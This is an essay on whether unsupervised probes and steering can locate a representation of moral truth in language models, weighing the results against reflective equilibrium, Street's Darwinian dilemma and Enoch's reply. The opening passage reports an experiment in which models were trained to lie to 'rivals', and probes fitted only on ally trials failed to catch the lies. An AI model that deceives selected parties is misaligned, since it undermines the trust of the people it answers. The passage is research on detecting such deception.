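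Despite aliasing, the fit may still find the right feature. Two other models, a Llama and a Mistral, learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was. On those models, probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Jayabahu also gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions about lying to rivals, without further training. For one wording, two probes got every held-out ally trial right. On the same rival trials, the probe fitted on that wording scored 0.080, while the probe fitted on another wording scored 0.986. Nothing in the ally trials showed which probe to trust.

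Jayabahu compares the result with earlier work on negation by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that a truth direction fitted only on affirmative statements mixes truth with something that depends on whether the statement is negated. Adding negated statements separates the two. In both studies, the remedy is to include cases on which the candidate features differ.

The experiment was limited to one game with single-letter answers. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, while the other had about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them with equal numbers, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. The prompt also states the secret value, so the better probe may have read a copy of it that the model retained. In a variant, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial still reached 1.000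 in the deeper layers, but none of three training attempts produced a model that lied only to rivals in that version. The model also may not use what the probe reads. When Jayabahu pushed the trained Gemma's activations along the probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

None of this affects the condition that anchors have to meet. An anchor separates two candidates only if they give different answers to it.

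### Why uncontested cases don't separate opinion from truth

The safest moral anchors are cases that almost everyone judges alike, such as burning a cat for amusement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* cites psychological and anthropological evidence that a few core values, including benevolence and fairness, are universal. Where these values don't conflict, people across cultures agree about what to do. The entry's example is Peter Singer's case in which a passer-by can save a toddler from drowning in a shallow pond but would ruin a new suit.

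These cases work like Jayabahu's ally trials, because they can't distinguish moral truth from majority opinion. If there is a moral truth and it is at all like what people suppose, both it and majority opinion condemn burning the cat and require saving the toddler. Adding ten thousand more such cases wouldn't help tell them apart. The moral equivalent of a rival trial is a case where the researcher knows that most people are wrong.

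Suppose she is convinced that eating meat is wrong and uses that judgment as an anchor. This rules out majority opinion and the Kantian. A colleague who is just as convinced of the opposite would keep those two and rule out the vegan and the utilitarian. Each would end up with a confident, consistent feature that passed all their tests, and the model's activations would give no reason to prefer one anchor to the other.

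A feature for the opinions of whoever wrote the anchors would pass any set of them, which is the human simulator problem again. A model is unlikely to have a feature for one researcher's views, but it may well have one for the views of people with her education and politics, and that would fit her anchors nearly as well. Jayabahu could avoid this problem because the program that ran the game had set the secret value, so the labels for the rival trials didn't come from anybody's judgment, but ethics has no such independent source of labels.

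### Past moral errors

The uncontested cases include none in which a majority was mistaken, but history seems to offer some. Most citizens of ancient Athens accepted slavery, and almost everyone now agrees that they were wrong, so a researcher could use slavery as an anchor without starting an argument.

| Anchor | Athenian opinion | Present opinion | What the anchor excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbing a guest is wrong | agrees | agrees | neither |
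| Owning a slave is wrong | disagrees | agrees | Athenian opinion |
| A moral truth that most people today reject | unknown | disagrees | present opinion |

The slavery anchor separates earlier opinion from present opinion. This is useful if old books make up much of a model's training text, since the search might otherwise return the morality of those books. But the anchor doesn't separate present opinion from truth, because people today can list only the errors they have recognised, and present opinion is already right about those. The researcher needs an anchor for the third row, which would have to be a truth that most people reject, so no uncontested case can fill it.

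More recent reversals have the same limit. According to the *Moral Epistemology* entry, the dominant view in the United States and Europe until recently was that homosexuality is morally impure, and the dominant view now rejects this. An anchor on that question would exclude the older view and the present opinion of countries where it still prevails. It would not exclude the present opinion of countries where attitudes have changed, even if that opinion is wrong on other questions.

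Past moral errors may share a pattern that extends to cases nobody has corrected yet. Those who accepted slavery denied full moral standing to the people who suffered from it, and they benefited from doing so. Vegetarians argue that the treatment of farm animals fits this pattern, and opponents of abortion argue the same about the treatment of fetuses. A feature that matched either view would also match the trusted judgment that slavery was wrong, so the historical cases alone don't settle which extension of the pattern is correct.

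A model trained only on texts from before the campaigns against slavery would allow a better test. The researcher could use moral cases that were uncontested at the time to pick out a feature, then check whether it agreed with later verdicts on slavery, the rights of women and the treatment of animals. If it agreed on several largely unrelated questions, it would represent something other than the majority opinion in the training text, though it might still represent the views of a farsighted minority, such as Bentham's. The test also assumes that the later verdicts are better than the earlier ones. Most of us believe that, but we can't judge it neutrally because we hold the later verdicts ourselves.

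### Coherent systems and credible starting points

Philosophers have long raised this problem against coherentism, the view that a belief is justified when it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two standard objections. The isolation objection is that coherence is a matter of how beliefs fit each other, so it is unclear why it should be a guide to anything outside them. The alternative-systems objection is that for every coherent system there are conceivable others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. The 64 columns of moral answers illustrate the second objection, since all of them are consistent and any two conflict.

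Most influential coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. On a common version of this reply, called weak foundationalism, coherence can't justify beliefs on its own, but it can strengthen beliefs that already have even slight warrant. The philosopher C. I. Lewis compared this to witnesses in court, whose agreement can support a verdict that no single testimony would.

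The arithmetic of witnesses shows why the initial warrant matters. Suppose a juror thinks it equally likely that the accused was or wasn't at the scene, and then ten witnesses, who have not spoken to each other, all testify that he was. If each witness is right 60% of the time, the odds that he was there are

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10} \approx 58 \text{ to } 1,$$

or about 98%. If each is right only half of the time, the odds stay at 1 to 1, however many witnesses agree. If each is right 40% of the time, their agreement makes it about 98% likely that he wasn't there. And if nine of the witnesses merely repeat the tenth, their agreement adds nothing to his 60%. Moral judgments raise both worries, since it is disputed whether they are any better than chance, and people learn many of them from their parents and neighbours.

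#### Rawls's method

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium resembles an anchored search more closely than coherentism in general does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method starts from "considered judgments", which a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also allowed her to discard judgments she makes with hesitation. She then looks for principles that would explain her judgments, and revises whichever of the two seems weaker until they agree. In the wide version, she also tests both against rival principles, philosophical arguments and what is known about people and society.

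Considered judgments can be revised, whereas an anchor used as a hard filter never changes. Someone can begin by judging that eating meat is fine and later give that judgment up. Rawls called even convictions such as the wrongness of religious intolerance only "provisional fixed points". Unlike anchors, considered judgments also range from verdicts on particular cases to general principles.

Because of this second difference, the method can depart from majority opinion in a way that anchoring on cases cannot. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Carla, a researcher who anchored the majority's two premises about suffering and enforced the inference would reach the unpopular conclusion about meat. But the researcher could also restore consistency by rejecting that conclusion and at least one of the premises, and Rawls accepted that there may be no unique equilibrium, even for one person.

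A researcher could make anchors revisable too, by adding them to the loss with a weight:

$$L = L_{\text{coherence}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{anchors}}$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the search ignores the anchors, and when it is very large, the search almost never violates them. Baumberger and Brun describe reflective equilibrium similarly, as a stable position between a "conservative" pull from the starting commitments and a "progressive" pull from the inquirer's epistemic goals. Canavan and colleagues mixed labels on easy questions with label-free training on harder ones, which helped only partly. In ethics, adjusting $\lambda$ wouldn't separate present opinion from truth, because present opinion can have a near-zero loss on both terms when the anchors are uncontested.

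#### Brandt's objection

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that Rawls's defenders had given no reason to think that the more strongly a person believes a moral judgment, the more credible it is. R. M. Hare shared this objection, which Norman Daniels summarises in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* as "coherent fictions are still only fictions". Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath later argued that Rawls's conditions restrict how a person forms a judgment but not its content, so even the judgment that we are required to kill people at random could meet them. In an anchored search, a calm and well-informed sadist could supply the anchors, and the search would return a sadist's morality.

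One reply is that the revisions remove bad judgments. Few people who considered every relevant argument would still think that random killing is required. But according to the current encyclopedia entry, somebody with an unshakeable commitment to that view might, much like a scientist who follows every procedure but won't give up creationism. The comparison is of limited help, because creationism conflicts with fossils and with measurements of the age of rocks, which other people can check, whereas critics of random killing can appeal only to arguments and to other moral judgments.

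Harvard University's course handout *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007) describes a different reply, which Daniels made in 1979. He thought Brandt's objection wrongly treats considered judgments as observations. Daniels saw them as more like theoretical claims, because people defend them with reasons instead of describing the conditions in which they made them. He also thought it was too early to demand credentials for these judgments, since nobody will know what would make a moral judgment reliable until there is a better account of what moral facts are. This may be a fair defence of a long inquiry that can revise its starting points, but it offers little help to a researcher who has to decide today which answers to put in the loss.

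T. M. Scanlon considered what someone should do when she meets a person who started from different judgments and reached a different equilibrium. He thought she should look for the point where they diverged, ask which of them judged better there, and perhaps change her own mind. She doesn't have to conclude that they are both justified. Two researchers whose anchors conflict could do the same and might well learn something, but they would be settling the question by moral argument, without help from the model.

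Brandt's alternative was to leave out moral judgments. Brandt (1990), in *The science of man and wide reflective equilibrium*, compares Rawls's result with asking what moral system we would want for our society if we were fully rational and expected to spend our lives in it. He had earlier proposed choosing principles based on desires that have survived as much criticism from facts and logic as possible. Daniels answers that society shapes people's desires just as it shapes their moral judgments, and that facts and logic alone can't remove its influence. If Daniels is right, replacing moral anchors with facts about what people want would still mean relying on inherited starting points.

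The most modest defence grants considered judgments only a little initial credibility. Catherine Elgin, for example, thinks we should presume in favour of commitments that are initially tenable, unless we have good reasons to give them up. She thinks that beliefs without such commitments could be coherent only because they ignore inconvenient considerations. This position seems the most plausible, and it is close to how people argue about ethics. It requires moral judgments to be at least slightly more accurate than chance, like the 60% witnesses. Scientists can show that eyesight meets this requirement by explaining how light from an object causes an accurate belief about it. Daniels concedes that we have no such causal explanation for moral judgments, but adds that we don't have one for mathematics or logic either.

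Rawls avoided the issue in 1974 by calling reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. On that reading, the method describes a person's sense of justice. By analogy, an anchored search would describe the moral outlook of the people who chose the anchors, including how they would judge cases they had never considered.

### What anchors do achieve

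An uncontested case such as kidnapping can show which end of a probe means "wrong", but probes make mistakes, so relying on one such anchor is risky. If a probe answers 75% of moral questions correctly when read in the right direction, a single anchor identifies that direction 75% of the time. With the majority verdict of five anchors, this rises to about 90%, and with nine, to about 95%, if the probe's errors are independent.

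Anchors also rule out features unrelated to morality. A feature with values set by coin tosses has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching twenty anchors. Features that merely correlate with wrongness, such as violence or illegality, are harder to rule out because they match most of the obvious anchors. Better-chosen cases can exclude them without relying on a disputed judgment.

| Anchor | Is it wrong? | Feature that the anchor excludes |
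|---|---|---|
| A surgeon amputates an infected leg with the patient's consent | no | bodily injury |
| A farmer hides a Jewish family from the Gestapo | no | illegality |
| A man mocks a grieving friend to amuse his colleagues | yes | illegality |
| A courteous salesman sells a pensioner a policy he knows to be worthless | yes | an unpleasant tone |

This applies Jayabahu's remedy to ethics, and it works because the feature and the moral verdict lead to different answers. Almost everyone agrees with the labels.

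The same procedure can exclude more than a researcher intends. If she adds the case of killing one patient to save five, which most people judge wrong, she excludes the simple utilitarian's judgments along with the coin tosses. A utilitarian would reply that she has mistaken a common error for a known truth. Because she chose the anchors by how widely people agree about them, they can eliminate a minority view, even a correct one, but never the majority's. According to the *Moral Epistemology* entry, critics call reflective equilibrium morally conservative. The charge applies with more force to this search, because its anchors can't change.

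## Could constraints that need no moral labels pick it out?

Every anchor brings in somebody's moral judgment. Requirements about how a readout behaves would avoid this, because a researcher could check them without knowing any moral answers. Similarly, an inspector who knows no law can test a judge by checking whether her rulings change with the defendant's surname. Logical consistency is one such requirement, but it excludes none of the serious candidates. Researchers have tried or proposed several others.

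### Invariance

A readout of moral truth should be context-independent, meaning that its score stays the same when only the speaker or the phrasing changes. This rules out readouts that track the view of whoever is speaking in the prompt, or accidental features such as a stray word.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built a version of this requirement into a search for factual truth called VINC-S, which it described in 2024. The researchers wrote each statement in several paraphrases and measured how much a direction $w$ changed its score among them:

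$$\text{invariance}(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}_j\,(w \cdot \phi_{ij})$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is the list of activations for the $j$-th paraphrase of statement $i$, and the best possible value is zero. The search maximises a weighted sum of this quantity and three others, which favour confidence, opposite scores for a statement and its negation, and (optionally) agreement with some labels. This problem has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point.

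The team tested paraphrase invariance on the models of Mallen and colleagues, which make errors when the name "Bob" appears. They fitted the direction on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. The best settings reached an average AUROC of 0.648 across all layers. A much simpler method, which takes the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, reached 0.63. They concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful, though they expect the idea to work better with more capable models.

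Cluster normalisation tries to remove the distracting feature before the search begins. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) tested it on the film reviews with Alice's opinions. Suppose one activation is +1 when the last word of a text agrees with Alice and −1 when it doesn't. Alice agrees with half of all the texts that end in "positive", so the activation averages 0 across them, and subtracting that average changes nothing. The search can then find her opinion. If the reviews she liked are separated from those she disliked, every text ending in "positive" in the liked group has +1 and every text ending in "negative" has −1. Subtracting the average for each ending within that group leaves zero everywhere, which removes her opinion. The true sentiment still varies within each group, so it remains.

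The method has to form these groups without labels for Alice's opinion. It averages the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair, which should keep what they share, including her opinion, and remove the difference between the true half and the false one. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the averages. The table shows percent accuracy on Mistral 7B.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
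|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Cluster normalisation did not help when Laurito and colleagues changed the wording of the whole prompt. On a set of common misconceptions, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful professor. With cluster normalisation, the scores were 65% and 76%. Every question in a run has the same prompt, so the method has no groups to separate. The researchers accept that it doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what the model simulates somebody knowing.

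Canavan and colleagues found that the method gave no appreciable gain against their professor's answers, though it should handle this kind of distraction. One possible reason is that Alice's opinion took only two values, while the professor's answer was a different number in each problem, so the pairs may not have formed two clear groups.

Moral questions would cause a further difficulty, because the correct answers would have to be balanced within every cluster, not only across the whole dataset. If a cluster contained only questions about torture, all with the same right answer, the method would remove the verdict along with the distraction. Laurito and colleagues also assume that the average of a pair contains no information about the answer. That is reasonable for film reviews with a neutral template, but "Is it wrong to torture a cat?" has a horrible subject whichever answer follows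 it, so the clusters might form around the verdicts.

Even if a belief stayed exactly the same whoever was speaking in the prompt, it might not be the moral truth. It could be the average opinion in the training text or the opinion of one fixed person, such as Bentham's view of bear-baiting, since neither depends on the speaker. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava and colleagues warn that label-free methods may fail where consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong, and such beliefs would pass this test too.

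Ethical theories would also pass. A readout that applied consequence-based reasoning to every question, for example, would be fully invariant. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) provides some evidence that language models have separable representations of rule-based and consequence-based moral reasoning. The study pairs each style of reasoning with each verdict, so a direction for "reasons from consequences" can't simply be a direction for "approves".

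A model can also be invariant for a bad reason. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) gave models a Norwegian version of the moral foundations questionnaire, after a short persona description that stressed either care and fairness or loyalty, authority and purity. The answers of the three models that passed the questionnaire's attention checks shifted substantially in the expected directions. Prompts couldn't shift the answers of the models that failed the checks at all, but this isn't evidence that those models had firm moral views.

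Finally, a moral verdict should sometimes depend on the place. Driving on the left is wrong in France but required in Britain, and a friendly gesture in one country may be a serious insult in another. A researcher who requires verdicts to stay the same across cultures has to allow for such cases, which means deciding which cultural differences matter morally. Moral relativists would reject the requirement altogether.

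### Convergence

Physicists who measure the charge of the electron by unrelated methods get the same number, and the best explanation is that the charge really has that value. If the same moral readout came from models with different designs and training data, that might need a similar explanation. Requiring such agreement would exclude the accidents of a single training run and the opinions that one company trained into its assistant.

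Current models agree because they learned from much the same human writing. ICM came close to the crowd's moral judgments on models from three different developers. Models even agree about how partisans see the world. All eight that Kozlowski and colleagues tested changed in similar ways when they took on a political persona.

Suppose that each of $n$ models estimates how wrong an act is, and that their errors are equally large and have a correlation $\rho$ with one another. Averaging the models is then worth only as much as averaging

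$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, ten models are worth 1.10 independent models and a thousand are worth 1.11. The number can never exceed $1/\rho$. Adding models cannot remove an error that they all inherited.

Researchers could try to break the link by training a model on text with no moral judgments in it. This would be difficult, because words such as "cruel", "murder", "coward" and "thief" contain moral judgments, and so do laws, obituaries and most novels. If the filtering worked and the model still developed a feature that was high for kidnapping and low for returning a lost wallet, this would show that the model didn't need moral writing to draw that distinction. But a feature for suffering, or for what people try to prevent, would also separate the two cases, and the model could learn either feature from plain descriptions of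 events.

The researchers would also have trouble finding the feature. CCS needs a question such as "Is it wrong to eat meat?", and the filtered model would never have encountered "wrong" in its moral sense. They could teach it the word with a few examples, but those examples would be anchors. If they found nothing, that would be easier to interpret, because it would suggest that the moral features of ordinary models come from human moral writing.

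Agreement between unrelated minds would still be only indirect evidence of truth. For most of history, people in cultures that had never met agreed that the sun travels round a stationary earth, because that is how it looks from the ground. Moral agreement might likewise come from a shared situation. Agents that live together, remember what the others did and can retaliate will usually do better by keeping their promises, whatever else they want. If humans, octopuses and AI systems all condemned promise-breaking, the usefulness of promises could explain their agreement, much as evolutionary debunking arguments explain human moral beliefs without assuming they are true.

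Agreement would be stronger evidence if no such common advantage could explain it. Suppose that several systems, trained on separate data, all concluded that it is wrong to create happy people when doing so makes existing people slightly worse off. This would be surprising and should raise our confidence in the conclusion somewhat. But we would want to see how they reached it. If they gave an argument that people could follow, the argument would be better evidence than the number of systems that accepted it.

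### Causal role

A readout can be invariant and shared by many models without affecting what those models do. A stronger requirement is that the feature guide the model's own moral judgments and choices. Researchers test this with two kinds of intervention.

Ablation removes a direction. If $x$ is the list of activations and $p$ the direction, the new activations are

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot p}{p \cdot p}\,p.$$

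Ablating $p = (1, 0)$ from $x = (3, 4)$, for example, gives $(0, 4)$, which has no component along $p$. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, $x' = x + \alpha v$, so a positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the feature and a negative one should weaken or reverse it. If ablating the feature for "wrong" did not change a model's moral answers, the model presumably based them on something else.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, carried out this check on a task close to moral judgment, deciding which of two texts is better. They wrote contrast pairs in which one version ended by naming Choice 1 as better and the other Choice 2, then applied PCA to the differences. On chatbot answers that panels of people had compared, these label-free probes reached an F1 score of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

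The direction also looked general. With Llama 3.1 70B, how well a label-free probe did on a dataset depended little on which of the six datasets it was fitted on, although they ranged from summaries of news articles to the order of events in a story. Most of the six directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with each other, ignoring sign. Someone looking for the model's own sense of "better" could reasonably have thought they had found it.

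The researchers then removed the probe's direction after every layer, at the last position in the prompt, and asked the models to compare the texts again. Across five models with 2 to 70 billion weights, F1 changed by between −0.01 and +0.03, whether the probe had been fitted with or without labels. Maiya and colleagues take this as evidence that their probes had not found features the models use.

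They offer two explanations. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions probably separate good texts from bad ones, and the probe finds only one of them, so the model can use the others. The probe may also detect something other than the judgment itself. It uses activations from the word that names the choice, once that word is in the text, but the model makes the choice just before. The probe may therefore show how the model evaluates an answer already given, rather than how it arrives at one.

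Schouten and Bloem explain another reason, which is geometric. The direction that best separates two groups of activations need not be the direction in which they differ. Suppose a model represents wrongness along $(1, 0)$ and the anger of the writing along $(1, 1)$. An act with wrongness $a$ and anger $b$ has the activations $(a + b,\; b)$. A probe pointing along $(1, -1)$ recovers wrongness exactly, because $(a + b) - b = a$. An act with wrongness −1 and anger 2 has the activations $(1, 2)$. Adding $(1, -1)$ gives $(2, 1)$, which raises wrongness to 1 but also lowers anger to 1, whereas adding $(2, 0)$ raises wrongness to 1 and leaves anger unchanged. A good probe can therefore be a poor tool for intervening, and a weak or confusing effect doesn't prove that the model lacks the feature.

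Other researchers use interventions to choose directions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* adds a vector for a moral foundation, such as care, to the activations at the last position, and chooses the layer by whether adding more of the vector has a larger effect. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) takes the difference between the activations after a history of good deeds and those after a neutral history. It does this at two positions in every layer but the last, which gives 62 candidates for a model with 32 layers, and keeps the one that steers the model's choices best on a validation set. A direction chosen this way affects the model's choices because it was selected for that effect. But the direction in *Echoes of Deeds* represents whether someone has behaved well in the story so far, and a model that continues the story in character might use it without judging any act right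 or wrong.

Requiring a causal role also fails to exclude a feature for pleasing the user. If an assistant represents how much the user will like each possible answer, steering that feature would change its moral advice. Researchers could detect the feature by asking the same question as a hunter and as a vegan, because its scores should differ. Requiring both causal role and invariance therefore excludes a feature for pleasing a particular user, but not one for what most users, or the company's raters, would like to hear.

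Requiring the feature to affect the model's choices may also be too strict. Some philosophers think that a person, whom they call an amoralist, can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and not care. A model might similarly represent moral truth, perhaps because doing so helps it predict what thoughtful people write, but base its choices on something else. The requirement would then rule out the feature the search was meant to find.

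### Responsiveness and stability

A moral verdict should change when the morally relevant facts change, and only then. It should also survive further argument and the correction of factual mistakes. If someone condones boiling lobsters only because he believes they feel nothing, his verdict ought to change when he learns otherwise. These constraints exclude features that don't depend on the facts, such as an act's reputation or the tone of its description.

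Current models do badly on stability. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) used pairs of cues that were identical except that they pushed towards opposite choices. If a researcher tests only a hint in favour of saving the younger of two patients, and it raises that choice from 40% to 60%, they still don't know whether the opposite hint would lower it by as much, by less, or not at all. The paired design revealed asymmetries, and some cues moved the model away from the option they favoured. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's concurrent work varied surface details, point of view and persuasive cues in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Together, the two studies support the conclusion that moral judgments "are not stable properties of the model alone".

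Researchers can adjust these qualities directly, which makes them harder to use as evidence. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that steering along the right directions reliably changed how much models' moral judgments responded to context, for all three kinds of moral variation it tested. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its steering vectors by contrasting the activations of stable and unstable moral reasoning. If researchers can adjust how responsive a model is, somebody has to choose the setting, and no setting is correct without a view about which parts of the context ought to matter.

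The candidate views disagree about that. Each row of the table below changes one fact about a case, and the entries show whether that change should affect the verdict.

| Fact that changes | Most people | Utilitarian | Vegan campaigner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child in danger wears a red coat, not a blue one | no | no | no |
| The victim is a pig, not a dog | yes | no | no |
| The person in need lives abroad, not next door | yes | no | yes |
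| The death is intended, not a foreseen side effect | yes | no | yes |

Testing for the colour of the coat is uncontroversial, but it excludes none of the three. Testing any of the other rows would exclude at least one, but choosing the right entry for that row means settling a moral question. The requirement to respond to relevant facts is therefore neutral only until someone specifies which facts are relevant.

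Correcting factual errors does more. People don't need to agree about ethics to check whether lobsters react to injury in ways that suggest pain. A search could compare a model's verdicts before and after it receives accurate information, and reject a feature if its verdict stays the same when the information removes the reason for it. This would exclude the parts of majority opinion that rest on factual mistakes, and leave what most people would think if they knew the facts. That is an improvement, but the views of a slave-owner who knows that slaves suffer would still pass this test.

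Stability under argument is harder to define, because a dogmatist who never changes his mind is perfectly stable. We want a model to change its view in response to good arguments but not bad ones, and philosophers disagree about which arguments are good. Researchers could avoid this problem by presenting the same five arguments in all 120 possible orders and checking whether the model always ends with the same verdict. A verdict that changes with the order depends partly on chance. If the verdict stays the same, the model's reflection has at least reached a definite conclusion, though a model that applied a utilitarian rule throughout would also pass without learning anything from the arguments.

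If the prompt sounds like a philosophy seminar, an apparent gain from reflection might also be just a change of role, like the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues saw in long conversations.

### All the constraints together

Each requirement excludes something, so combining them might work better than using any one alone. In the table, "could pass" means that the result depends on how the particular model works.

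| Feature | Invariance | Convergence | Causal role | Responsiveness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stray word in the prompt | fails | could pass | could pass | fails | fails |
| View of whoever is speaking | fails | passes | could pass | could pass | fails |
| What pleases this user | fails | passes | could pass | could pass | fails |
| What the developer approves of | passes | could pass | could pass | could pass | could pass |
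| What most people think | passes | passes | could pass | passes, by its own standard | fails where it rests on factual errors |
| What most people would think if informed | passes | passes | could pass | passes, by its own standard | could pass |
| Utilitarian verdicts | passes | passes | could pass | passes, by its own standard | passes |
| Moral truth, if the model represents it | passes | could pass | could pass | passes | passes |

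Combining the constraints removes features that change with the prompt, which caused most of the failures in the experiments on films and mathematics. Informed majority opinion and the verdicts of a thorough ethical theory can still meet every requirement, and so can a developer's preferences if other companies share them. Moral truth meets the requirements no better than these do, and requiring convergence and a causal role could exclude it while keeping the others.

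Adding requirements also raises the risk of discarding the right feature by accident. If the right feature has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent, noisy tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five.

A researcher could accept several surviving views and rely only on questions to which they all give the same answer. This would work if one of them was true, whichever it was. Of the six questions in the earlier table, most people, the utilitarian and the Kantian agree only that kidnapping a child for ransom is wrong. The surviving views conflict on the other five, including eating meat and lying to the murderer, and none of these requirements gives a reason to prefer one view.

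## Does the answer depend on what moral truth is?

Informed majority opinion satisfies every constraint that needs no moral labels, and so do the verdicts of someone who applies utilitarianism consistently. Whether a readout that returned one of them would count as a success depends on what makes a moral claim true. On some accounts, the moral truth is what people would think if they were better informed, while on others the two can differ.

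### Facts that cause nothing

Non-naturalism is the form of moral realism on which moral facts are not the kind science studies. On this view, burning a cat is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, but its wrongness has no effects and no instrument could detect it. A successful readout would match such facts even on questions where everyone is mistaken.

Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, gave the classic reason to doubt that anyone could have evidence for moral facts. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." His thought is evidence for protons because the best explanation of it includes a real proton, which left the trail. If his training and expectations explained the thought equally well without a proton, it would not be evidence. Now suppose you turn a corner, see children pour petrol over a cat and set it alight, and immediately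 think that this is wrong. The children, the cat, the fire and your moral upbringing are enough to explain your thought, and adding that the act really is wrong explains nothing more.

Harman considers a possible exception, in which the children burn the cat because it is wrong. He replies that their belief that it is wrong explains what they do, whether or not the belief is true. He also compares ethics with mathematics. Numbers don't cause anything either, but physicists need mathematics to explain their observations, and nobody seems to need moral principles in this way. For the same reason, arithmetic helps a model predict text, but a separate representation of moral truth would hardly help.

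The consequence for a label-free search follows from Bayes' rule. Take two rival principles, that suffering matters whoever suffers and that only human suffering matters. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the hypotheses that each of these is the true principle, and let $D$ be the whole training text. Then

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}.$$

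If moral facts don't influence what people believe or write, every sentence in $D$ is equally likely on both hypotheses, so the middle fraction is 1 and the text doesn't change the odds. The text can be evidence that lobsters feel pain, but not that their pain matters. A model's weights and activations come from the text, so they contain no further evidence. The model may well represent the true principle, since philosophers have written down both principles, but nothing in the data shows which is true.

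Non-naturalists usually reply that people can know moral truths by reflection, without any causal contact with them, just as they know mathematical truths. If so, human beliefs are some guide to moral facts, and a model trained on those beliefs could be one too.

### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that realists cannot explain why human beliefs would be a guide to moral truth. Her first premise is that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay help with help. Hardly anyone thinks that altruists deserve punishment. Ancestors who looked after their children left more descendants, which explains the pattern well. Selection worked mainly on simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response,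 which we seem to share with chimpanzees. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that a situation called for killing another male's offspring, and our considered moral judgments would differ too.

The realist then has to say whether these selective pressures had anything to do with the moral truth. Street argues that if they did not, our values are like a boat that sets out for Bermuda but goes wherever the wind and tides push it, and could arrive only by luck. Reflection can't correct this, because we can test a value judgment only against the non-moral facts and our other value judgments, and selection has influenced those judgments too. The same objection applies to ICM, which tests each moral label against the other labels.

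A realist might say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street answers that this is poor science. A creature that overlooks a predator gets eaten, but overlooking a non-natural moral truth has no similar consequence. A simpler explanation is that ancestors who felt they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants. This explanation also covers people's common tendency to treat outsiders worse than their own group, which many now think is a mistake. A realist can hardly explain that tendency by saying that it is correct. This part of her argument is disputed. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts are flawed.

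Language models are one step further from moral truth than people are. Natural selection influenced people's moral judgments, people wrote text, and training adjusted the models to predict it. If Street is right, neither natural selection nor training rewarded correct answers to moral questions.

### Enoch's third factor

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that non-naturalists have to explain why our moral beliefs would match independent moral truths. On his view, the truths don't cause the beliefs and the beliefs don't create the truths. But two things can also match because a third factor is responsible for both, as Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains in a summary of his argument. For example, two newspapers may print the same football score without copying each other because both sent a reporter to the match. Enoch developed his answer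 further in a 2011 book, *Taking Morality Seriously*.

Enoch's explanation has three steps.

1. Survival, or whatever else selection favours, is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favoured creatures that valued things which promote survival.
3. Selection therefore pushed our beliefs towards things that really are good, although their goodness played no part in the process.

Horn objects in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism* that the first step is too weak to support the conclusion. Someone could accept that survival is somewhat good but think natural beauty is so much more valuable that we should all sacrifice ourselves to increase it. Countless coherent moral systems include this premise, and most are nothing like ours.

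Horn's more basic objection is that Enoch's first step is itself a moral judgment, and Enoch set out to explain why moral judgments are reliable. Suppose you discover that a cult leader brainwashed you into believing his drug-induced visions. You could not check the visions against your beliefs about the supernatural, because those beliefs came from the visions and would agree with them even if the drug gave him no insight into the supernatural.

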